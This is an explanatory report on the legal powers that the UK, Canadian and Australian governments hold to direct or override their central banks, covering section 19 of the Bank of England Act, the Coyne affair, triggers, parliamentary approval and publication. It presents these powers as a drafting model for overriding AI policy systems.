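# Government powers to direct or override independent central banks, and what an override of AI policy systems would need

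## What central bank independence leaves to the government

A central bank is the public institution that manages a country's money. Its best-known task is monetary policy, which mostly means setting one very short-term interest rate so that prices do not rise too fast. In most rich democracies, the central bank sets that rate without asking ministers. Several of these countries still keep an override power, which is a standing legal power that lets the elected government replace an independent body's decision with its own without passing a new law. Ministers use this power by giving a binding instruction called a direction (the UK Treasury does so by formal order, and Canada calls it a "directive"). Anyone drafting a power to overrule an AI system that sets public policy can use override powers over central banks as a working model.

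### From an interest rate to prices and jobs

On 5 November 2026 the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), the nine people who set interest rates at the Bank of England, raised the UK's main rate by a quarter of a percentage point to 4%. Inflation was 3.5%, above the 2% target. The committee expected it to reach about 5% by mid-2027 because conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices.

Bank Rate is the interest rate the Bank of England pays commercial banks on the money they hold with it. According to the Bank's *Interest rates and Bank Rate* (2026), commercial banks usually respond to a rise by charging more for loans and paying more on savings. People with mortgages then have less to spend on other things, and saving looks more attractive than buying. Firms with fewer customers find it harder to raise prices, so inflation slows. The Bank's *About a rate of (general) interest* adds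 that Bank Rate and its expected path move longer-term interest rates, asset prices and the exchange rate.

The same chain affects jobs, because a rise in interest rates can influence whether a firm takes on more staff, as the Bank of England acknowledges in its *Inflation and interest rates FAQs*. The harm can come well before the benefits. In November 2026 the committee raised the rate because it expected high energy prices to spread to other prices and wages, although it had seen little evidence of this by then.

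### Why governments gave the decision away

A minister facing voters may find that sort of decision hard to make. Until 1997 the UK's finance minister, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, set interest rates on the Bank's advice. Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*, recount that Chancellor Ken Clarke repeatedly rejected the Bank's advice to raise rates in the months before the May 1997 election. Ed Balls, then economic adviser to Labour's Gordon Brown, later said that Labour, then in opposition, kept its plans for an independent Bank out of the campaign because it feared opponents would present them as a vote for higher rates. Brown announced the change within days of Labour's victory.

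One argument for delegation is that ministers promise low inflation, then stimulate the economy before a vote. In the economic theory behind independence, a government can break its promise even without an election or a bad motive. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but that once houses stand there, the government ought to protect them. The government can announce that it will never pay for dams and levees, but people know it will protect the houses once they exist. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams and levees. This problem is called time inconsistency, because the plan that is best today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

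Inflation works the same way if unemployment drops below its "natural" rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) gives a simple model of this, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 6%, but the government wants 4% because taxes and benefits keep employment lower than it should be. Each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The ideal inflation rate is zero, and the government tries to minimise (unemployment − 4)² + (inflation)².

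| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public believes a promise of zero inflation, and the government keeps it | 0% | 0% | 6% | 4 |
| The public believes the promise, and the government breaks it | 0% | 1% | 5% | 2 |
| The public foresees the temptation | 2% | 2% | 6% | 8 |

Breaking a promise that people believe halves the government's loss, but people who can do the same calculation will not believe the promise. If they expect 1% inflation, the government's best choice is 1.5%; if they expect 1.5%, its best choice is 1.75%. Inflation settles at 2%, where a further surprise would do more harm than good, and the country gets the higher inflation without the extra jobs.

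In the general version, inflation settles at (aα/b)(1 − k)Uⁿ. Uⁿ is the natural rate of unemployment, k is the fraction of it that the government aims for, α is how much one point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment, and a and b are the weights on unemployment and inflation. Barro and Gordon's policymaker has the same preferences as the public but still does worse than one who could make a binding commitment. If an upcoming election leads ministers to weigh unemployment twice as heavily, inflation in the example rises to 4% and unemployment stays at 6%.

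Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules does not lead straight to an independent central bank, because a rule needs only a technical office to apply it, as Debelle and Fischer pointed out in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* in 1994. The case for independence owes more to a 1985 paper by the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does and leaving that person free to respond to shocks. In the example, a banker who puts double weight on inflation brings it down from 2% to 1%. But such a banker does too little for output and jobs when a shock hits, so Debelle and Fischer concluded that a central bank can be too independent. They also cite a 1992 model of an override power by Lohmann, in which the government may overrule the conservative banker but incurs a penalty for doing so.

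The evidence supports delegation, though less firmly than its advocates sometimes suggest. *Don't Take It for Granted* (Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl, 2025) reproduces a comparison of 18 countries from 1970 to 1999, in which those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation and steadier output. The correlation largely vanishes after 1999, probably because most countries had by then reached both high independence and low inflation. Debelle and Fischer had earlier raised two doubts. A nation that hates inflation may produce both an independent bank and stable prices, without the bank's independence causing the stability. And in their data, countries with more independent central banks lost more output in recessions. Those larger losses are a reason to keep some political control, but they don't show what kind.

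### Independence over the means, not always the goal

Debelle and Fischer also drew the distinction that most later discussion relies on, between freedom to choose the goal and freedom to choose the means. A bank with goal independence decides for itself what monetary policy should ultimately achieve, and could decide, for example, that steady output matters more than steady prices. A bank with instrument independence decides how to pursue the goal, whoever chose it. New Zealand's central bank, whose contract with the government fixed precise goals, had instrument independence but not goal independence. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither.

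The UK follows the New Zealand pattern. Parliament has made price stability the Bank's primary objective, and the Treasury defines that objective in a remit, the government's published statement of the goal the central bank must pursue. The MPC sets the interest rate. Allen (2022), in *Models of Central Banking and the Organisation of the Bank of England*, writes that the government was "told, not asked" about interest rate decisions. The European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) have more discretion. Treaty or statute sets their broad objectives, but each chose its own 2% inflation target.

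### Five ways in which a government can still prevail

An elected government that dislikes what its central bank is doing can change the remit, appoint new members, remove officials, pass a new law or issue a direction under an override power, though not every government has all five options.

Changing the remit is the mildest and most routine of the government's powers. The Chancellor must restate the Bank of England's remit at least once a year, and Chancellors have used the occasion to change it. In 2013 the Treasury explicitly allowed for trade-offs in how quickly the Bank brings inflation back to target after a shock. In March 2021 it added the move to a net zero economy to the economic strategy that the Bank has to support. But the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee still decides what interest rate will meet the remit, so changing it is of little use to a minister who is content with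 the 2% target but thinks the committee has misjudged how to hit it.

Appointments are a slow way to influence policy, because the government has to wait for a vacancy and each new member has only one of the MPC's nine votes. The government also cannot be sure how an appointee will vote.

If the law permits it, a government can remove an official instead of waiting for their term to end. President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Sherman (2026) reported in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* that on 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court allowed Cook to stay in post while she contests the dismissal. On the same day, the court held that presidents may fire the heads of other independent agencies at will. No president has removed a Fed official since the system was created in 1913, according to SCMP's *Supreme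 Court rejects Trump’s bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026). Removing an official does not in itself change interest rates, but it gives every remaining official a reason to consider their own job when they vote.

A new law can do anything the constitution allows, but seeking one means a public fight. In 1961 the Canadian government, which thought monetary policy was too tight, introduced a bill to declare vacant the post of the central bank's governor, James Coyne. The House of Commons passed the bill and the Senate rejected it, but Coyne resigned anyway. Kronick and colleagues trace Canada's present override power to that episode. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation that serves central banks, warns in *Relations with government* that changing the central bank law in the middle of a conflict may damage the bank's autonomy for a long time.

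A direction differs from all of these. Ministers can issue one quickly because they don't need a vacancy or a new statute, although parliament may have a say afterwards. The committee must follow a direction, whereas under a new remit it still uses its own judgment to set the rate. A direction covers a particular policy and, in many versions, a fixed period, so the bank otherwise remains independent. Officials also keep their posts unless they choose to resign. An override power therefore looks more drastic than a remit letter but, in some ways, milder than a dismissal.

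Governments also pressure central banks without using any legal power. The United States has no override power over monetary policy, yet *Executive Override of Central Banks in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Skinner and Salib, 2020) lists a series of presidents who pressed the Fed in private or in public. Lyndon Johnson complained to Fed chairman William McChesney Martin that Martin would not print the money needed for the war in Vietnam. In 1971, Richard Nixon was recorded urging Martin's successor, Arthur Burns, to push his colleagues on the Fed's rate-setting committee.

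Skinner and Salib suggest, based on this, that a narrow and open override power might paradoxically protect independence better than having no such power. They judge the British powers by a test from Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, who would accept an override if it is transparent, subject to legislative scrutiny, limited by clear criteria and rarely used. Their comparison of two countries cannot show whether a formal power replaces informal pressure or adds to it, since a president with a power of direction could still have made the telephone calls.

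### Powers that governments hold and do not use

Override powers are uncommon, but five of the eight central banks that Salib and Ghazaleh compare are subject to one: those of the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and China. In all five countries, the government sets the inflation target or helps set it. The other three banks, the Fed, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan, set their own targets, and no minister can override them. Override powers thus tend to apply to central banks that have only instrument independence, meaning that they choose how to meet the target but do not set it alone.

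The democracies in the first group have almost never used their power to override the central bank. The UK Treasury has had a general power to direct the Bank of England since 1946 and has never used it. For the first half-century it had little need to, since the Chancellor decided interest rates anyway. In 1998 Parliament removed monetary policy from the general power and gave the Treasury a narrower power over it, in section 19 of the Bank of England Act. The Treasury has not used that power either, even during the global financial crisis, the pandemic and the highest inflation in decades.

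Ministers with a legal power to override their central bank have almost never used it, and a lack of conflict does not explain why. In a BIS survey of 40 central banks, 19% reported that between 1990 and 2007 their legislature had passed a formal resolution or comment on them outside the normal review, or had held an exceptionally heated debate about them. The BIS also found that serious conflicts with governments are infrequent in industrialised countries but do occur from time to time.

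## How a direction would be issued under UK law

The UK government's power to override monetary policy is contained in section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998*, which is headed *Reserve powers* and has seven short subsections. The Treasury has never made an order under it, so the only guides to how one would work are the section's wording, what ministers told Parliament when the bill was going through, and the general law on government powers.

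### From the 1946 power to section 19

The Labour government that nationalised the Bank of England in 1946 allowed the Treasury, after consulting the Governor, to give the Bank any direction the Treasury thought necessary in the public interest. The Treasury needed no emergency or vote in Parliament to do this, and a direction could last indefinitely. According to Salib and Ghazaleh, the then Chancellor praised the Act for having "a minimum of legal rigmarole". The Treasury now holds four powers of direction over the Bank. Skinner and Salib rate this one lowest on Paul Tucker's test, because the public interest is its only criterion and ministers don't have to submit its use to scrutiny.

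When Gordon Brown made the Bank independent, he promised tighter limits on directions about monetary policy. In HM Treasury's *Letter to the Governor on the new Monetary Policy Framework* (1997), he wrote that the government could instruct the Bank on interest rates for a limited period if, in "extreme economic circumstances", the national interest demanded it. The government could give these instructions only through "subordinate legislation approved by Parliament", meaning a legal instrument that ministers make under powers in an Act.

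The Governor, Eddie George, took the plan to the Bank's board on 7 May 1997. The minutes, *A Court of Directors at the Bank* (1997), show that he thought the override sensible. His example was a shock like the oil price rises of the early 1970s. After such a shock, he thought, the Bank itself would recommend that the government accept the first jump in prices and concentrate on stopping it from turning into lasting inflation.

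One board member, Sir David Scholey, asked what would happen if the Bank's own members of the MPC wanted to raise interest rates by 3% and the government thought this ridiculous. George, the Governor, replied that if inflation justified the rise, it was very difficult to see why a government would want to step in, unless there had been a supply shock. He said this even though Ken Clarke had been rejecting his advice to raise rates only months before.

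The Act came into force on 1 June 1998, according to *The Bank of England Act* by Peter Rodgers (1998), the Bank's Secretary. Section 10 added the words "except in relation to monetary policy" to the 1946 power, and section 19 created a replacement power for monetary policy. The new power is wider than Brown's letter suggested because it covers all monetary policy, so the Treasury could also direct quantitative easing (QE), in which the Bank creates money to buy government bonds. It is also quicker to use, because the Treasury can act first and ask Parliament afterwards.

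### Making the order

Suppose the MPC raises Bank Rate from 3.75% to 4% and the Chancellor wants it back at 3.75%.

The Treasury must first consult the Governor, but it does not need the Governor's consent and has no duty to consult the other eight members of the Monetary Policy Committee. Section 19 does not require anyone to publish what the Governor said. Salib and Ghazaleh report that the House of Commons Treasury Committee has partly filled that gap by saying it would expect to question both the Chancellor and the Governor urgently and to give the evidence to Parliament.

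The Treasury must then be "satisfied" that the direction is required both in the public interest and by extreme economic circumstances. The public interest test comes from the 1946 Act and is easy to meet. A Chancellor who believes that the MPC has made a bad mistake could honestly say that correcting it is in the public interest. The need for extreme circumstances keeps section 19 from being a general right of appeal against the MPC. The word "required" is also strict, because a direction may help in a crisis without being required by it.

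If the Treasury is satisfied, it makes an order by statutory instrument, which is a public legal document, so ministers cannot give a direction by telephone. The order can take effect at once. It could fix Bank Rate, for example at 3.75%, and Salib and Ghazaleh suggest the MPC might then have nothing left to do. Or it could give the Bank a different objective, such as protecting jobs, and let the committee choose the rate that best meets it.

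The order may also change the statutory rules about the MPC, as long as the changes are consequential on the direction. Normally the Bank must promptly publish the committee's decisions, and later the minutes, which record how each member voted. Salib and Ghazaleh presume this power is meant to free the committee from procedures that might get in the way during a crisis. But the Treasury may make such changes "as the Treasury think fit", and it might argue that a committee with no decision to take has no need to publish minutes. The public would then not learn the members' views when it had most reason to want them. A drafter who copies this clause could easily exempt the publication rules from such changes.

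After making the order, the Treasury must lay it before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless each House has passed a resolution approving it. This gives the House of Lords a veto, since the Parliament Acts, which let the Commons eventually pass most bills over the Lords' objections, do not apply to orders of this kind. By convention the Lords rarely reject such orders, but it is still odd that an unelected chamber could stop the elected government from overruling a committee that is also unelected. If either House rejected the order, it would stay in force until the 28 days ended, because section 19 does not provide for it to lapse sooner. Even if both Houses approve the order, it lapses after three months.

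### What happens to the Bank's objectives

While the order is in force, section 11 of the Act has no effect. That section sets out the Bank's duty to maintain price stability and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. The remit also loses its legal purpose, since the Treasury issues it to define the terms used in section 11.

All of this happens however narrow the direction is. If the Treasury ordered the Bank only to buy a fixed amount of government bonds, the Bank would still lose the statutory goal that guides its interest rate decisions. The Treasury could avoid this by writing a replacement goal into the order, but it does not have to.

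The current Governor, Andrew Bailey, objected to this feature in particular when a House of Lords committee asked him about the power in May 2021. He said that suspending price stability would be "a catastrophic mistake" and that nobody had discussed using the override with him during the pandemic. Eight days later Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's former adviser, told MPs that officials had talked in March 2020 about finding emergency powers to make the Bank buy government debt if investors refused to lend. The Chancellor then told the Lords committee in a letter that neither he nor Treasury officials had attended meetings about using the power of direction.

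A direction might not achieve what Cummings described. UK law separately forbids the Bank from financing the government directly. One exception covers action in pursuit of the Bank's monetary policy objectives "within the meaning of section 11", but an order would suspend that section. Other exceptions would still apply, including those for buying government bonds from investors and for the government's old overdraft at the Bank. The Treasury could therefore probably direct the Bank to buy bonds in the market, but its power to make the Bank buy new debt directly from the government is much less certain.

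### Counting the days

The 28-day limit excludes any time when Parliament is dissolved for an election or prorogued (formally closed between sessions), or when either House is adjourned for more than four days. The three-month limit has no exclusions.

In an ordinary month this makes no difference. An order dated 3 March 2025 would have needed approval by 30 March and, if approved, could have lasted until 2 June. In the summer it does make a difference. The House of Commons rose on 22 July 2025 and returned on 1 September, then rose again for the party conferences on 16 September and returned on 13 October.

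Take an order dated 23 July 2025, the first day of the summer recess:

- The 40 days from 23 July to 31 August do not count.
- The 16 days from 1 to 16 September are days 1 to 16.
- The 26 days from 17 September to 12 October do not count.
- 13 October is day 17, so day 28 is 24 October.

But the three months end on 22 October, two days before the deadline for approval, so the Treasury could have directed monetary policy for the maximum period without a vote in either House.

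Whether the order can run for its full three months without a vote depends on the length of the recesses. The three months after 23 July contain 92 days, so Parliament's long breaks must take up more than 64 of them. In 2025 they took up 66. In 2024 the Commons rose later, on 30 July, and an order dated the next day would have lapsed on 23 October, a week before the end of its three months, unless Parliament had approved it.

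A general election opens a wider gap. In 2024, Parliament closed on 24 May, the new one met on 9 July, and the Commons then sat until 30 July. An order dated 25 May would have expired on 24 August, when at most 22 days would have counted towards the 28.

| Date of order | Long breaks that do not count | Approval needed by | End of three months | Could it last three months without a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
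| 25 May 2024 | 25 May to 8 July; 31 July to 1 September | 7 September or later | 24 August | Yes |
| 31 July 2024 | 31 July to 1 September; 13 September to 6 October | 23 October | 30 October | No |
| 3 March 2025 | None | 30 March | 2 June | No |
| 23 July 2025 | 23 July to 31 August; 17 September to 12 October | 24 October | 22 October | Yes |

These dates use only the Commons calendar. Days when only the Lords is away do not count either, so allowing for them could only make the approval deadline later.

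The election case is more worrying, because the fear that ministers would cut interest rates before a vote was a main reason for making the Bank independent. A government would still have to be satisfied that circumstances were extreme, and a new government could revoke the order, but only after people had voted.

A direction in July would cause an uproar, and ministers would probably ask the Speaker to recall the Commons. But the Speaker recalls the House at ministers' request, so MPs who opposed the direction could not force a recall. This parliamentary check is weaker than the one Brown described in 1997, when he wrote that the government could use the power only through legislation "approved by Parliament".

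The gap looks like a drafting accident, and other emergency legislation avoids it. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is on a long break, it must return within days. An override power could use the same rules.

### Who decides what is "extreme"

The Act does not define "extreme economic circumstances". When MPs examined the bill in December 1997, they asked the responsible Treasury minister, the Economic Secretary, to explain which of the main economic events of the previous 25 years would have qualified. She did not think the term would have covered Black Wednesday, the day in September 1992 when the UK was forced out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, a system that limited movements between currencies. She thought it might have covered the Gulf War,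 because of the war's effect on oil supplies.

She was less forthcoming about the loan that an earlier Labour government had needed from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). According to Hansard for the Lords debate on 4 March 1998, the Earl of Home complained that she had called this "an interesting point" and said no more. He said he could hardly think of a worse situation short of war. Home had just returned from South-East Asia, where a financial crisis had spread to countries whose economies had not been in severe trouble. He wanted to add "or financial" after "economic" so that the government could act in such a crisis. Lord Peston thought this unnecessary because he had assumed that "economic" already included "financial".

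In the Commons, MPs considered removing the word "extreme". The Conservative David Heathcoat-Amory argued that the emergency power would not help with a milder supply shock. If oil prices pushed inflation up a little, he said, the law would require the Bank to raise interest rates even if it thought this unnecessary (Hansard, 22 January 1998). Parliament passed the clause without either change. Chancellors have since used the remit to allow for milder shocks.

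Salib and Ghazaleh suggest a comparison with the "1-in-200-years" events that insurers must be able to withstand. Taken literally, that would be a stricter standard than the minister's, since she thought an event only six years earlier might have qualified. Her examples are too few to amount to a test, but they suggest that a humiliating failure of economic policy is not enough.

More importantly, the Treasury applies the test itself. The order is lawful if the Treasury is "satisfied" that the conditions hold, even if a judge would disagree. Salib and Ghazaleh expect a court to be reluctant to replace the Treasury's view with its own.

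An order could still be challenged in court. In *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against a minister who had used a similar power to direct local councils when "satisfied" that they were acting unreasonably. The judges accepted that weighing the facts was the minister's job, but held that a court could check whether the facts existed and whether the minister had understood the legal test. By the same reasoning, a court could strike down an order if the Treasury had not really consulted the Governor, or had relied on a crisis that was not happening. It would be much less likely to strike one down because it judged a real crisis to be severe but not extreme.

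A court challenge could also come too late, because a direction lasts three months at most and a case with an appeal could easily take longer. Borrowers and investors would already have acted on the new interest rate, and a judgment could not undo that.

### Whether the Treasury could renew a direction

Section 19 neither permits nor forbids the Treasury to make a second three-month order when the first runs out. The 1946 power allows directions "from time to time", and section 19 lacks those words, but this probably makes little difference. Under the Interpretation Act 1978, which sets general rules for reading statutes, a power can be used repeatedly unless the contrary intention appears.

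Opponents of a second order would say that the contrary intention does appear, because a three-month limit achieves little if the Treasury can keep making new orders. The Treasury could answer that the limit still forces it to consult the Governor again, be satisfied again that circumstances are extreme, and win two more votes. The Treasury's argument seems stronger where both Houses approved the first order and the crisis has continued.

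The Treasury's case would be far weaker if Parliament had not approved the first order. Read literally, section 19 would let the Treasury make a new order every 28 days without ever winning a vote in Parliament. A court could well find that this defeated the purpose of requiring approval. A drafter can avoid this uncertainty with one sentence stating whether a direction is renewable, how many times, and whether the first renewal needs approval in advance.

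### The separate power for a banking crisis

Section 19 is of little use to a Chancellor who wants the Bank to rescue a failing lender. During the 2007–08 financial crisis, Alistair Darling asked officials whether he could use the 1946 power to make the Bank lend more to the markets. Parliament later gave the Treasury an explicit power to direct the Bank in the Financial Services Act 2012. Skinner and Salib say this power was meant to put the Chancellor's authority beyond doubt where public money is at risk.

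Under the power set out in Better Regulation's *Treasury power of direction*, the Treasury can direct the Bank to give one or more financial institutions help that goes beyond its ordinary lending to the market. It can also direct the Bank's use of its "stabilisation powers", the legal tools for dealing with a failing bank. The Treasury can give these directions only if the Bank has notified it of a risk to public funds or if it has provided certain kinds of financial assistance. It must also be satisfied that further conditions on threats to financial stability and the protection of public money are met.

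The Bank has a legal duty to notify the Treasury of a material risk to public funds, so it cannot keep the Treasury out by staying silent. Under a 2017 memorandum on crisis management, published by the Bank of England, only the Chancellor and the Treasury decide whether and how to use public funds. The case for ministerial control is simpler here than in monetary policy, because taxpayers bear the losses if a rescue fails and ministers answer to taxpayers.

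Which power the Treasury would need to direct government bond purchases could depend largely on how government lawyers classified them, because no statute defines "monetary policy". Buying bonds to bring inflation back to target is monetary policy, and the Treasury could direct the Bank to do it only under section 19. In autumn 2022, however, the Bank bought government bonds to stop a wave of forced selling by pension funds, and it described this as a financial stability operation. The Treasury could argue that the 1946 power still covers purchases of that kind. The Bank of England's 2018 collection of its constitutional documents shows that this power now excludes only monetary policy and the Bank's supervision of banks and insurers. Under the 1946 power, the Treasury would need neither extreme circumstances nor a vote in Parliament.

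### The call to use section 19 in 2022

The rise in mortgage costs in autumn 2022 led Tax Research UK, a campaigning blog, to call for the power to be used. Its post *The government can set interest rates* (2022) objected to ministers, including Thérèse Coffey, then deputy prime minister, telling interviewers that the Bank set interest rates and that a mortgage crisis would therefore not be their fault. The post pointed out that section 19 lets the Treasury intervene, and argued that unaffordable mortgage bills for millions of households were an economic emergency.

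The Treasury made no order. Salib and Ghazaleh note that governments of all parties have repeatedly committed themselves to the Bank's operational independence in the remit letters.

The blog was right that ministers had a choice. They could have started the process in section 19, and the Treasury would have judged whether circumstances were extreme. But the minister who took the clause through committee had not thought that Black Wednesday qualified, and on that day the government raised interest rates from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%. In addition, inflation was above 10% in October 2022, so an order would have suspended the Bank's duty to maintain price stability when prices were rising at their fastest rate in decades.

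A direction might not have helped many of these households anyway. The rate on a two-year or five-year fixed mortgage depends on where lenders expect interest rates to go over that whole period. The Treasury could have held Bank Rate down for three months, but if lenders had concluded that inflation would last longer as a result, new fixed-rate mortgages could have become more expensive.

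## Choices in drafting the power: Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia both allow ministers to overrule the central bank without an emergency or a parliamentary vote. As written, their powers are easier to use than section 19 in the UK. The deterrent is mostly political, because ministers have to win their colleagues' agreement, put the instruction in writing and show Parliament what they ordered.

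### The Coyne affair

The Canadian government's 1961 bill to remove James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, grew out of a public quarrel. Kronick and colleagues recount that Coyne had criticised Prime Minister John Diefenbaker's government in speeches, and the government had attacked the Bank's policy in return. Ministers had no legal power to change that policy. They had a large majority in the House of Commons, but the opposition Liberals dominated the Senate and blocked the bill. Coyne then resigned.

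The bill dealt only with Coyne's job. A government that objected to high interest rates could therefore try to remove the governor without committing itself to a different rate.

Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, would take the post only if the government clarified who had ultimate responsibility for monetary policy. In a public statement that August, he said that the Bank should ordinarily run monetary policy, but that a government that disapproved of the policy had the right and the responsibility to direct the Bank to change it. He added that a governor who could not carry out the new policy in good conscience should resign.

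Coyne had also asked for a directive power, so two governors in a row wanted the government to be able to overrule them. Such a power can help a governor, because a minister who could issue a directive and chooses not to has in effect accepted the Bank's policy, and will find it harder to tell voters that someone else is to blame for high interest rates.

Parliament added the power to the Bank's statute in 1967. In 1992 a parliamentary committee chaired by John Manley recommended keeping it. Kronick and colleagues describe a stricter understanding than Rasminsky's, under which any directive would lead the governor to resign immediately.

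### The trigger

Under section 14 of the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), a finance minister who wants to reverse a quarter-point rise in the Bank's interest rate needs only a "difference of opinion" with the Bank about the monetary policy to be followed. The same section requires the minister and the governor to consult regularly. Section 11 of Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* also requires a difference of opinion, and the finance minister, called the Treasurer, must first try to reach agreement with the central bank's board.

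This kind of trigger is easy to prove, which leaves little room for legal dispute. It also covers slow failures. A central bank that misses its target year after year may do a lot of damage without causing an emergency, and a British Chancellor would struggle to use section 19 against it.

But a difference of opinion also arises when a minister wants cheaper mortgages before an election. The Canadian and Australian triggers cover both that minister and one who is correcting a real blunder, so the rest of the clause has to deter misuse.

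Ministers in Canada and Australia could not use their powers to help a central bank that agrees with them, as Eddie George imagined British ministers doing after an oil shock. A Canadian minister who agreed with the governor, for example, could not issue a directive to take the blame for an unpopular policy, because a directive requires a difference of opinion.

A Canadian minister can also act slightly earlier than an Australian Treasurer. The minister can act on a disagreement about the policy "to be followed", which could arise before the Bank announces a rate rise, while the Treasurer has to object to a policy that the board has already determined.

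In Australia, the power can be triggered only by a disagreement about whether the policy is "directed to the greatest advantage of the people of Australia". But since March 2025 the Monetary Policy Board, which sets interest rates, has had a narrower duty to choose the policy it thinks best contributes to price stability and full employment. The board could fully meet its duty under the Act and still give the Treasurer grounds for an override.

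The 2025 changes did not alter the wording of the override. The older text, which the legal database AustLII reproduces as *Differences of opinion with Government on questions of policy*, has the same six subsections on resolving a dispute. There is a case for letting an elected government judge the national interest more broadly than a central bank can. If Parliament does not intend to allow this, it should amend the trigger whenever it amends the central bank's goal.

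### Who decides

In the UK, the Treasury can make an order on its own. Canada's Minister of Finance must consult the central bank's governor and then get approval from the Governor in Council, in practice the cabinet. Australia's Treasurer can only recommend an order. The Governor-General makes it on the advice of the Federal Executive Council, the formal body through which ministers advise the Crown.

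Collective approval protects the central bank against a finance minister who has a grudge or is trying to impress party members in a leadership contest. It also prevents a prime minister from blaming the finance minister later. It gives little protection against a government that has made up its mind, but it adds almost no delay because ministers can meet within a day.

Australia's Act also combines the override with a strong statement of independence. Since March 2025 it has provided that, "Subject to this Act", each member of the Monetary Policy Board has complete discretion and "is not subject to direction from anyone (including direction from the Government)". Those opening words preserve the government's power to give an order under section 11. Without them, board members could refuse an order by citing their own independence, and the government would have to go to court during the dispute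 that the power exists to settle.

### What each side has to put on record

Australia gives its central bank a formal chance to object. If the Treasurer and the board cannot agree, the board must immediately give the Treasurer a statement about the dispute. The Treasurer may recommend an order only after receiving it. Ministers therefore have the board's argument before they decide, and they know that Parliament will eventually see it too.

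The word "then" could let the board delay an order, because it suggests that there can be no order until the board has delivered its statement. A board that took three weeks to draft its statement would be breaking the law, but section 11 sets no deadline in days and does not allow the Treasurer to go ahead without the statement. A drafter could give the board 48 hours and let the government proceed after that.

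The Secretary to the Treasury, the department's most senior official, would be in an awkward position. The Secretary is one of the nine members of the Monetary Policy Board and has a vote. The Act provides that the Secretary sits on the Board in an individual capacity, but the Secretary could still help write a statement against the Treasurer and then advise the Treasurer on how to answer it.

When the Treasurer tells the board which policy it must adopt, the Treasurer must also tell it that the government accepts responsibility for that policy. This makes it hard for ministers to deny responsibility for interest rates, as British ministers did in 2022. The Treasurer must add that the government will take any further action it considers necessary because of the new policy. For example, if the government ordered lower interest rates while inflation was high, it might need to raise taxes to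 restrain spending. The board could not enforce this promise, since the government decides whether any action is necessary.

Canada's section 14 contains nothing comparable. The minister must consult the governor, but the governor has no right to have a statement published, and the minister does not have to accept responsibility explicitly. The understanding that the governor will resign partly makes up for this, because the public can see from a resignation that something serious has happened, and the departing governor can explain why.

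Resignation is a crude safeguard, though, because a minister would lose the governor whether the directive postponed a rate rise by a month or abandoned the inflation target. That may discourage frivolous directives, but it also discourages modest and justified ones. If a minister went ahead anyway, the country would lose its most experienced central banker in the middle of a crisis. The resignation would not stop the directive either, because the Act passes the governor's powers to the Deputy Governor when the post is vacant, and the Bank would still have to comply.

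Rasminsky's original version seems better. It held that the governor should resign only if unable to carry out the policy in good conscience, so a governor who thought a directive mistaken but tolerable could stay. Australia's written statement is better still for most disputes, because the board can explain its disagreement without anyone having to resign.

### How specific the direction must be

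A Canadian directive must be "in specific terms". In late October 2026 the Bank of Canada raised its benchmark rate for the first time in three years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* (2026). A minister who disliked the rise would have had to give a specific order, such as to reverse the increase and make no further increases before 31 March 2027, rather than tell the Bank to do more for growth. Anyone could then have checked whether the Bank had complied, and borrowers and savers would have known whose decision it was.

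However, specific instructions become outdated when conditions change. If energy prices jumped in January, the Bank would still have to hold its rate until the directive ended or the minister changed it.

An Australian order has only to "determine the policy to be adopted by the Bank". It could set an interest rate, or tell the board to give employment priority over inflation for a time. A general order makes better use of the board's expertise, but it also makes it less clear who is responsible. If the economy then did badly, ministers could blame the board's interpretation of the order, and the board could blame the order. Canada's wording is better for overruling a particular interest rate decision. A government that wants to change the central bank's priorities would do better to change the bank's remit openly.

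Neither Canada's section 14 nor Australia's section 11 suspends the central bank's statutory goals, a feature of British law that Andrew Bailey called catastrophic. The goals therefore still apply to any decisions that the government's direction leaves open. If an Australian board thought the directed policy was bad for price stability, the Act would still require the board to carry it out.

The two powers also differ in scope. Canada's covers only monetary policy, and the Act elsewhere distinguishes securities purchases for monetary policy from purchases to promote financial stability. A governor could therefore argue that a directive did not cover the Bank's purchases in a market panic. The same problem arises in the UK. It hardly matters in Australia, because the Monetary Policy Board determines both kinds of policy and section 11 covers any policy that one of the Reserve Bank's boards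 determines. Section 11 also covers the policies of the separate payment systems board and, read literally, those of the board that oversees the Reserve Bank's internal management. This is much more than a government needs to settle a dispute about interest rates.

### Publication

The Canadian minister must publish a directive immediately in the Canada Gazette, the government's official journal. Kronick and colleagues write that the government must also publish its rationale, but section 14 requires only the directive, so a minister could comply without giving reasons.

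Australia requires the government to release much more information but allows it to do so much later. The Treasurer must present the order, the board's statement and a statement by the government to each House of Parliament within 15 sitting days of telling the board about the order. Australia's Parliament sits in blocks of a week or two with long gaps between them, so 15 sitting days can easily take months. The House of Representatives dissolved for an election on 28 March 2025 and did not meet again until 22 July. If the Treasurer had told the board about an order on 28 March, the papers would not have been due until early September.

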